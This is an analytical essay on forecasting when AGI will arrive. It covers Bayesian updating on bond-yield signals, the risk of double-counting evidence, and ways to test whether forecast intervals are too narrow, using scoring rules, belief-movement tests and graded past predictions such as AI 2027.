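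This also shows how Bayes' rule relates to pooling. Her new forecast is a mixture of her original forecast and the one she would hold if she trusted investors completely, weighted by her trust in them *after* seeing the yield. Her probability for the first two years is therefore $0.19 \times 2\% + 0.81 \times 15\% \approx 12.5\%$. Ordinary pooling keeps the weight fixed, however surprising the market-implied forecast is.

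The likelihoods for informed investors affect the result much more than the 70% does. Raising the 70% to 90% changes none of the four arrival probabilities in the 30% row by more than a percentage point. But if the likelihoods for informed investors were 40%, 50%, 65% and 75%, even 90% trust would give 11%, 41%, 29% and 19%, almost the same as 30% trust with the original likelihoods. Two forecasters who disagree about how far to trust the market may therefore still agree on the result, or may disagree on it because they chose different likelihoods.

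Chow and colleagues defend a high level of trust in markets with examples of prices reflecting information the public lacked. After the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, although no public information connected lithium to the bomb. After the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the responsible company before any official finding. These cases are impressive, but they involve shares, from which traders could expect to profit quickly. Someone who bets on AGI through 30-year bonds may never collect anything useful, so the examples support more trust in share prices than in long-term yields.

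Halperin now makes a narrower claim. In the Mercatus Center interview, he said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether markets expected growth of 5% a year, and that rates mainly rule out explosive growth soon. Someone whose definition of AGI doesn't require explosive growth should therefore use much flatter likelihoods.

### When does a signal widen a forecast?

In the worked example, the signal mainly moves the forecast later. The middle half of the original distribution runs from about 4 to 22 years. With 30% trust in the signal, it runs from 4.4 to 26 years, and with 90% trust from 8 to 45, if the probability after year 30 is spread evenly up to year 100. The range grows in years, but the ratio of its upper end to its lower end is nearly constant, between 5.5 and 5.8.

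The result is different for a confident forecaster. The next table starts with someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within two years. It also includes a stronger signal, whose likelihoods are 0.1%, 1%, 60% and 90% if investors are informed.

| Signal and trust | Within 2 years | Years 3 to 10 | Years 11 to 30 | Later | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 3 months to 7 years |
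| Original signal, 30% trust | 78% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 3 months to 8 years |
| Original signal, 90% trust | 57% | 23% | 15% | 5% | 4 months to 24 years |
| Stronger signal, 90% trust | 56% | 12% | 24% | 9% | 4 months to 29 years |
| Stronger signal, 100% trust | 2% | 4% | 68% | 25% | 11 to 73 years |

With 90% trust, the forecaster ends up unsure whether she or the market is right. Their dates are far apart, so her interval becomes much wider. With complete trust in the stronger signal, she abandons her original view and her forecast moves later. Her interval also becomes narrower as a ratio, with the late end about 7 times the early end, compared with 29 times before she looked at yields.

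A market signal therefore widens a forecast when the forecaster was confident, the evidence favours dates quite different from hers, and she only partly trusts that evidence. Even then, the forecast widens only towards later dates. Every row with a signal has a lower chance of AGI within two years than the original forecast.

### When nobody agrees what the signal means

To apply Bayes' rule, a forecaster needs to know which dates a signal favours, and economists disagree about this for movements in bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around AI releases that brought the forecast date of AGI closer. But yields have also fallen on bad news about AI. The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) reports that in one week in autumn 2026, 10-year yields dropped about 17 basis points and the Nasdaq 100 share index lost 5.5% as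 investors worried about slowing revenue growth at Anthropic.

Suppose that under one theory, yields have a 30% chance of falling if AGI will arrive within ten years and a 60% chance if it won't. Under a rival theory, these chances are reversed. A forecaster who finds the theories equally plausible puts the chance of a fall at 45% whether or not AGI will arrive by then, so a fall should not change her forecast. If she favours the first theory by 60 to 40, a fall lowers her probability of AGI within ten years from 60% to 57%. If she were certain of the first theory, the probability would drop to 43%.

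If a market signal is equally likely for every arrival date, the whole distribution stays the same, including its width. Confusing evidence of this kind is therefore not a reason to widen the forecast, unless the forecaster was confident partly because she had assumed that yields supported her. In that case she should remove the confidence that came from that assumption, which widens her forecast.

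The level of yields has the same problem, though economists dispute it less. Marginal Revolution quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, in whose model AGI has a negative but muted effect on yields at every maturity. If that is right, low yields are no evidence against early AGI, even when investors correctly foresee it. Doubt about the theory therefore lowers $k$, just as doubt about investors does. A forecaster who sees a 60% chance that investors are well informed and a 50% chance that the standard theory is right should use $0.6 \times 0.5 = 30\%$ for $k$.

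### Counting the same evidence twice

The price of debt issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, was also falling during the same week in autumn 2026. Investors were reacting to the same worries in the markets for shares, government bonds and CoreWeave's debt, so a forecaster who treated the three as separate signals would be counting those worries three times. Andrews and Farboodi's results could be overcounted in a similar way, because yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and corporate bonds all fell around the releases that brought the AGI date closer.

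The table returns to the original forecast, with 30% trust in investors.

| How the forecaster counts the evidence | Within 2 years | Years 3 to 10 | Years 11 to 30 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, once | 13% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Two separate signals from the same investors | 13% | 39% | 27% | 21% |
| One signal, twice | 10% | 36% | 30% | 23% |
| One signal, three times | 8% | 32% | 32% | 28% |

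Counting the signal three times has about the same effect as counting it once with 70% trust, so the forecaster more than doubles her trust in investors without meaning to.

The second row shows that even separate signals add less than one might expect. If the investors know nothing about AGI, both signals are worthless, so she should apply her doubt once to the pair, not to each one. With separate likelihoods $\ell_i$ and $m_i$, the combined likelihood is $k\,\ell_i m_i + (1-k)\times 0.7^2$.

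To avoid double counting, the forecaster can estimate, for each arrival date, how likely the second signal was *given the first*. Once she knows that yields fell because of worries about Anthropic's revenue, a fall in AI shares is hardly surprising whether AGI is 2 or 30 years away, so it should barely change her distribution.

Data centres create a similar problem, because technology companies borrow to build them and this borrowing can push up yields. A forecaster who treats both high investment and higher yields as evidence for early AGI may be counting the same investment twice.

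Traders also read forecasts. In February 2026, the research firm Citrini published an essay written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI had replaced so many white-collar workers that consumer demand collapsed. The essay went viral, and share prices fell at about the same time. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin for the Mercatus Center, said only that the market had "allegedly" reacted to it. Some forecasters also trade. Chow and colleagues mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written about betting against 30-year government bonds. If forecasts move prices, prices that agree with a forecaster may partly reflect forecasts from her own field.

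When a forecaster uses Bayes' rule to update on yields, her prior should be the forecast she would have made without seeing any. That forecast is hard to determine because the argument about interest rates has been public since January 2023, and she may already have moved her dates later because of it, or copied someone who had. If so, updating her current forecast on yields would count them twice.

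### The case for simply flattening

Flattening needs only one number, which a forecaster can set before looking at any prices, so it is hard to adjust the method to get a preferred answer. This is much easier to do with Bayes' rule, because the forecaster also chooses how much to trust the market. Starting from the same forecast and the same yield, someone who chooses 10% trust reports a 14% chance of AGI within two years, while someone who chooses 90% reports 4%.

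A forecaster can also flatten her distribution without knowing how AGI would affect interest rates, because she might still take her disagreement with investors as a sign of overconfidence. The closest published argument is Toby Ord's case for broad timelines, but Ord starts from experts who disagree in both directions, while low yields, if they are evidence at all, favour only later dates.

His Forethought essay contains a better reason for flattening the distribution. A chart in it shows the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI falling from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Forecasts that unstable justify wide intervals regardless of bond yields.

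The main objection to flattening is that it adds probability to the dates the market evidence counts against. In the example, the chance of AGI within two years rises from 15% to 18%, although low yields would be most surprising if AGI were that close. The result also depends on how the forecaster divides up the future. If she split the first two years into two periods, each of her five periods would move towards 20%, and the chance of AGI within two years would rise to 22.5%.

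A one-sided version avoids both problems. She could move a tenth of the probability before year 10 to later dates, in proportion to the probability already there. That gives 13.5%, 40.5%, 29% and 17%, within two percentage points of the Bayesian result with 30% trust. This version still needs only one number, which she can fix in advance.

### A template for a written rule

Forecasters who write the rule down before checking the market have much less room to bend it. Here is the worked example written as a rule.

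| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Original forecast | 15%, 45%, 25% and 15%, made without using bond yields |
| Signal | The 30-year US real yield is below 4.6%, which is 3 points above its level at the end of 2022 |
| Date read | 23 November 2026, when the yield was 3.19% |
| Likelihoods | 5%, 20%, 60% and 90% if investors are informed, and 70% otherwise |
| Trust | 30% |
| Evidence not counted again | Other bond yields, AI share prices, Metaculus |
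| New forecast | 13%, 41%, 28% and 19% |
| What would reverse it | The yield stays above 4.6% for three months |

A forecaster who prefers pooling would replace the likelihoods and trust with the market's distribution and its weight.

The rule should include the date because yields can move a lot in a few months. According to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), the US Treasury sold 10-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.438% in July 2026 and 2.903% in November. A rule that used this yield with a threshold of 2.5% would have given opposite results in those two months.

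The reversal entry matters because evidence has to be able to work in both directions. If a yield below 4.6% makes early AGI less likely, a yield above 4.6% must make it more likely. The likelihoods for a high yield are one minus those for a low yield, so the forecaster can calculate the result in advance: 19%, 51%, 21% and 9%. She expected a low yield with a probability of 60.5%, and the two possible forecasts average out to her original one. For the first two years,

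$$0.605 \times 12.5\% + 0.395 \times 18.8\% \approx 15\%.$$

A forecaster who would lengthen her timeline because of low yields but would explain away high ones is breaking this rule.

The two changes don't have to be the same size. High AI investment is weaker evidence for early AGI than low investment would be against it. A comment on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* compares this to chess. If computers couldn't play chess, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but Deep Blue could play it well in 1996 and AGI didn't follow. In the bond example, the evidence for early AGI has the larger effect instead. A high yield would raise the two-year chance by 3.8 points, while a low yield would lower it by 2.5, because a high yield would be more surprising.

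If the forecaster learns that the theory behind the rule is wrong, for example because new research shows that AGI would not raise yields, she should return to her original forecast. Adding a second adjustment to cancel the first would leave her with a distribution that nobody could explain.

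## How can a widening rule be tested before AGI arrives?

Writing down a widening rule makes it harder to bend, but doesn't show that it improves forecasts. AGI will arrive once at most, and one date can't show whether a forecaster's 80% intervals are the right width. A test therefore needs questions that resolve sooner and that the same people answered with the same methods, such as those about benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue or the size of the largest training run.

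Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes slow feedback on accuracy in forecasting existential risk, and a lack of good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes. AGI forecasting has the same problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, in which 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Participants' accuracy on those 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. A test on short-term questions can therefore show whether someone's intervals tend to be too narrow, but it gives little evidence about whose view of 2050 is right.

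### Counting hits and misses

The simplest test counts how many outcomes fall inside a forecaster's intervals. If she gives 80% intervals for 20 quantities, about 16 of the outcomes should fall inside. Suppose only 11 do. If she is calibrated and the questions are independent, the chance of doing that badly is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{11}\binom{20}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{20-k}\approx 1\%.$$

She is probably overconfident. If her stated spread were half the right size, her intervals would contain only 48% of outcomes, so she would get about 10 hits on average.

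Intervals that are slightly too wide are harder to detect. If 80% intervals actually contain 93% of outcomes, all 20 outcomes will fall inside them only 23% of the time. Even 19 out of 20 wouldn't be clear evidence that the intervals are too wide, because a calibrated forecaster gets at least 19 about 7% of the time.

The 1% figure also depends on the outcomes being independent, and AI benchmark results aren't, because one better training method can raise scores on coding, maths and science together. Suppose the 20 questions form four groups of five benchmarks, and in each group either all five outcomes fall inside the intervals or none do. A calibrated forecaster would then miss at least two of the four groups, and so get at most 11 hits, 18% of the time.

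AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) shows how much grouping predictions can change the result. Seven of the 15 predictions it grades are about computing power. Averaging all 15 gives progress at 75% of the predicted pace. Grouping them by category first gives 58% to 66%, depending on the method of averaging.

### The cost of the wrong width

Scoring rules avoid two problems with counting hits. Counting ignores how far the misses were from the interval, and it lets a forecaster cheat by giving very wide intervals for 16 of 20 questions and very narrow ones for the other four.

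The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. If she uses a normal distribution with the right centre, but her spread is $k$ times the right size, her average loss is

$$\ln k + \frac{1}{2k^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The unit is the nat. Losing 0.69 nats means giving the actual outcome half the density that a correct forecast would have given it.

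The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative curve $F$ with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome $x$:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(t) - \mathbf{1}\{t \ge x\}\bigr)^2\,dt.$$

Lower is better. For a forecast that names a single date, it is simply the number of years by which the date was wrong.

| Stated spread | Outcomes inside 80% intervals | Loss in log score (nats) | Increase in CRPS |
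|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the right size | 33% | 2.90 | 16% |
| Half the right size | 48% | 0.81 | 8% |
| Right | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| Twice the right size | 99% | 0.32 | 16% |
| Three times the right size | Over 99.9% | 0.65 | 47% |

Under the log score, a forecast loses much more by being too narrow than by being too wide. A forecast half the right width loses as much as one about 3.5 times too wide. Under CRPS, a forecast twice the right width loses more than one half the right width, because the penalty for a large miss grows only in proportion to its distance. The argument for erring on the wide side therefore depends partly on the choice of score.

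A forecaster who is unsure of her spread should still widen it a little under either score. If the right spread is equally likely to be half or twice hers, multiplying her spread by 1.46 gives the best average log score, and multiplying it by about 1.15 gives the best average CRPS. For AGI dates, both calculations should use log-time, though widening evenly in log-time still has the disadvantage of adding probability to next year.

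### Were past forecasts too fast or too slow?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, AI progressed faster than most participants expected. Across four measures, domain experts gave the progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave it 9.7%. The table rounds these probabilities and adds two rough calculations of what would have improved the superforecasters' forecasts. The calculations assume that each forecast is a normal distribution and that the stated probability is the chance of progress at least as fast as what occurred.

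| Measure | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Superforecasters, spread doubled | Superforecasters, median one standard deviation faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 21% | 9% | 25% | 37% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7% | 23% | 32% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 44% | 20% | 34% | 56% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 9% | 2% | 16% | 16% |

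Doubling the spread would have raised the superforecasters' average to about 25%, roughly what the experts gave without adjustment. Moving the median would have raised it to 35%. All four misses were in the same direction, so expecting faster progress would have helped more than expecting a wider range of outcomes.

It is difficult to choose in advance which way a rule should move forecasts. The same participants expected climate technology to improve faster than it did. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were \$3.50 per kilogram (experts) and \$4.50 (superforecasters), but the actual cost was \$7.50. A rule that moved every technology forecast towards faster progress would have made these forecasts worse.

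Under the log score, a forecaster whose spread is right but whose median is off by $d$ standard deviations loses $d^2/2$ nats. If she only widens, her best choice is to multiply her spread by $\sqrt{1+d^2}$, which reduces the loss to $\tfrac12\ln(1+d^2)$. With $d=1$, widening reduces the loss from 0.50 to 0.35. Moving the median one standard deviation in the right direction would remove the loss entirely, but moving it the wrong way would raise the loss to 2. Widening is therefore useful when she doesn't know which way her median is off.

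Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. A widening rule should therefore have to beat a trend line with error bars based on past misses.

### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that by early 2026 progress on its quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about \$20 billion a year instead of \$18 billion.

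At 65% of the scenario's pace, something it placed two years away would take about three. In log-time this is a shift of $\ln(1/0.65) \approx 0.43$, or half a standard deviation for a forecast as broad as the 2-to-18-year example. The grading therefore suggests lengthening the forecast, but it isn't evidence that a forecast of that width was too narrow. The scenario gave single values, not intervals, so its grades can't directly test how often outcomes fall inside a forecaster's intervals.

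In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from a change in the test, because the group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions. An earlier correction to one of its graphs had an even larger effect. The group found that progress in coding time horizons was at 66% of the pace on the original graph but 104% of the pace on the corrected one.

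Whether forecasts turn out too fast or too slow also depends on what counts as progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. Todd's scoring found most forecasts too slow, but those of AI company leaders too fast. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months, so multiplying their predicted waiting times by up to three would have worked well.

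### Predictions of AGI itself

Until AGI arrives, the predictions that can be graded are a biased sample, because every predicted date that has passed was too early, however good forecasters are as a group. We already know that a prediction of AGI by 2025 was too early, but if someone predicted 2060 and AGI arrives in 2030, nobody can mark them wrong until then.

*2025 in AI predictions* contains several misses of this kind. One is Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it grades as mostly false. In an older case, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that there would be human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and by 1999 he had moved his date to 2040. He first expected a wait of 22 years, but it has already lasted at least 38, so his estimate was too short by a factor of at least 1.7.

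AI Futures Project thinks Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg have held up well compared with their contemporaries. Kurzweil has predicted AGI by 2029 since 1999, and Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of AGI by 2028 since 2001. Those dates seem much less strange than they once did, but neither has passed, so the praise is so far based mostly on today's forecasters agreeing with them.

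Predictions about smaller events don't have this bias, because they can turn out too late as well as too early. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted that AI would beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports in mid-2024. According to Astral Codex Ten, both happened in late 2022. A rule that delayed all his dates would have made these two predictions less accurate.

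Smaller questions can also test parts of a long-range forecast. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the tournament participants' forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into a model built by Epoch AI. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 using the superforecasters' forecasts, and 65% using the experts'. When surveyed directly, the superforecasters said 3.75% and the experts 16%. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the survey question was about a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous record by at least 15%.

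The model's inputs can be tested now. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by about 6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch's range of 34% to 91%. If actual growth is closer to Epoch's range, the superforecasters' model date should move earlier. But the 3.75% was a separate answer to a direct question, not an adjustment of the model's output, so spending figures alone can't show which of the two is more accurate.

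### Did Lifland's correction work?

In April 2025, Lifland's model gave December 2028 as the date for a superhuman coder, and he moved it to 2030 to allow for unknown errors. This is the best-documented correction of its kind, but it is hard to grade. In December 2025, a newer model with its parameters set to their medians gave December 2031. AI Futures Project quotes Lifland as saying that 2030 now "looks more right" than the old model's date.

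There is some support for this. Lifland had worried about mistakes that nobody had found, and the group did find some. One version of the old model, with median parameters, had given January 2027. The group attributes the five-year difference from the new model to four changes:

- a smaller speed-up from AI doing AI research before it reaches the milestone (about two years)
- new parameter estimates (about one year)
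- slower growth in computing power and staff (about one year)
- counting the computing power that experiments need (about one year)

A bug explained part of the first change. All four moved the date later.

Agreement with a newer model still doesn't confirm Lifland's old correction, because a superhuman coder hasn't arrived. Lifland helped build both models and chose the parameters for the comparison, so the newer one partly reflects how his own views changed. If he had become more pessimistic for a bad reason, his old correction would have looked just as good.

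AI Futures Project's April 2026 update moved Lifland's date for the slightly easier Automated Coder milestone about a year and a half earlier, and the November update moved the group's forecasts earlier again. If a superhuman coder arrives at the end of 2027, the old model will have been a year late, and Lifland's correction will have increased the error to two and a half years. If one arrives in December 2031, the correction will have halved a three-year error.

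Assuming "2030" means the middle of that year, the correction helps only if a superhuman coder arrives after about September 2029. This is a clear test of whether he was right to lengthen the forecast, but one case provides almost no evidence about whether people should generally add a year and a half to their models' forecasts.

### Do forecasts move too much?

Researchers can also test forecasts before any outcome is known by looking at how they change. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting more certain.

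Let $p$ be her probability that an event will happen and $p'$ her next one. They measure movement by the squared change $(p'-p)^2$ and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50%. A little algebra gives

$$(p'-p)^2 - \bigl[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\bigr] = (2p-1)(p-p').$$

If she uses information well, she can't predict which way her forecast will move next, so $p'$ equals $p$ on average and the right-hand side averages to zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

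Two coin tosses show how this works. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 3/16$. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, so total movement is $1/16$. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so total movement is $1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16$. The average movement is $3/16$, the same as the initial uncertainty.

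Now take a forecaster whose probability of AGI by 2035 goes 40%, 60%, 45%, 65%, 50%. Her total movement is

$$0.2^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.125,$$

while her uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25. She has moved a lot without learning much. If this kept happening, it would mean that her probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%, so they were too extreme to begin with. This would be a good reason to widen her distribution, and it doesn't require waiting for AGI.

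One short series can't establish that, however. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for an event that starts at 50%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests the true limit is near 1.31. To reach even 1.31, a forecaster would need about 33 swings of 20 percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin recommend pooling many series until total movement is at least 3.

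They applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. In a large sports-betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. AGI forecasters who respond to every model release may therefore adjust their forecasts too much in ordinary months and too little when something important happens.

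### What about the history of AGI dates?

Most forecasters publish a median date instead of a probability for a fixed year, and dates are harder to test. A ten-year move in the median is surprising only if the forecast was narrow. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected squared movement of a forecast's mean equals the expected fall in its variance. The test therefore requires knowing how wide the forecast was, which makes it directly useful for judging width.

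Lifland's medians give a rough example if we treat them as means. AI Futures Project lists them as 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022, 2038 and then 2035 in 2024, 2032 that December, 2031, 2033 and 2035 during 2025, and the start of 2035 in January 2026. The April 2026 update moved his median about a year and a half earlier. The squared changes add up to about 274, so his 2021 forecast needed a standard deviation of at least $\sqrt{274} \approx 17$ years. In 2021 he gave slightly more than a 10% chance by 2036, 24 years before his median, which implies a standard deviation of about 19 years on the early side. His forecast was therefore probably wide enough for the changes that followed, even though its median was decades later than his current one.

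The average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to the chart in Toby Ord's essay. To apply the test, suppose the forecasts were lognormal with a log-time standard deviation of 1, and set a deadline 20 years after the first forecast. The probability of AGI by that deadline rises from 18% to 86%, while uncertainty falls only from 0.148 to 0.118.

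The result then depends on how many steps the change takes. A single jump would give movement of 0.47, about 16 times the fall in uncertainty. Five equal yearly steps would give 0.094, about three times the fall. Sixty equal monthly steps would give 0.008, which is less than the fall. A steady drift in one direction produces little movement, and the excess of movement over the fall in uncertainty while the probability rises to 50% largely cancels the shortfall after it passes 50%. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting drift.

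A more useful question for Metaculus would be whether anyone could have predicted the drift. If so, forecasters should have moved their dates at once, as Kokotajlo should have in December 2025. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi similarly argues that people should have made many of the November 2026 updates months before. But a few large surprises can also produce several years of movement in one direction without anyone having made an obvious mistake. Everyone on Metaculus saw the same surprises, so thousands of forecasters don't provide thousands of independent tests.

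Forecasts can move without new evidence when forecasters change what they are predicting. Kokotajlo's record since 2018 mixes forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, a "point of no return", and the automation of 99% of remote jobs. In August 2026, AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of its forecasters had already assumed this, but the group's documentation had implied the opposite. Comparing forecasts from before and after such a change can make a forecaster's views look unstable when the forecaster has only clarified the question.

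Metaculus helps by keeping the wording of each question fixed, but a chart that switches between its "weakly general AI" question and the stronger one would show a jump of about four years. The people who forecast also change from month to month. If this adds random errors of 3 percentage points to a monthly probability, it adds $2 \times 0.03^2 = 0.0018$ to the movement each month, or about 0.11 over five years. That is most of the 0.148 that the forecast should move in total before its deadline. A fair test would use one question, the same forecasters, and less frequent readings.

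### Designing a fair test

The forecaster should settle the rule before scoring any forecasts, using a template like the one for market signals. She then collects past model forecasts that gave full distributions for questions whose answers are now known. She applies the rule to each forecast using only information available on its date, and calculates the log score and CRPS with and without the rule. If the rule includes a weight $w$ on the model being wrong, she should choose $w$ on an early set of questions, such as those from 2022, and test it on a later set.

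She also needs to compare the rule with one that doesn't use the signal. The example rule in the previous section responds when the 30-year real yield is below 4.6%. All the yields available from the end of 2022 to November 2026 were below that level, so the rule would have made the same adjustment every time. She can't tell from its score whether watching bonds helped, because lengthening every forecast by a fixed amount would have done equally well. On the tournament's four AI measures, any rule that shifted forecasts toward slower progress would have made the score worse.

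A test can detect large effects with few questions if the questions are independent. If the model's spread is right, about 11 questions are enough to show, by two standard errors, that doubling it is a mistake. If the model's spread is half the right size, it takes about 28 to show that doubling it helps, because most of the benefit comes from a few large misses. Four groups of related benchmarks would not be enough to show either result convincingly, so the questions should also cover other measures, such as revenue, electricity use and hiring.

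Past forecasts are also a flawed test because anyone designing a rule now knows that AI beat most expectations between 2022 and 2026. A rule with a fat early tail will do well on those years whether or not it is sensible, so a forecaster also needs to test it on new questions. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for its prediction but wishes the company had also made intermediate predictions. To find useful questions, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

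The tournament's next questions also resolve in 2030. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. A widening rule that raised this to 3% would improve the log score by 1.1 nats if he does and worsen it by 0.02 if he doesn't, so it would improve the expected score if the real chance is above 1.8%.
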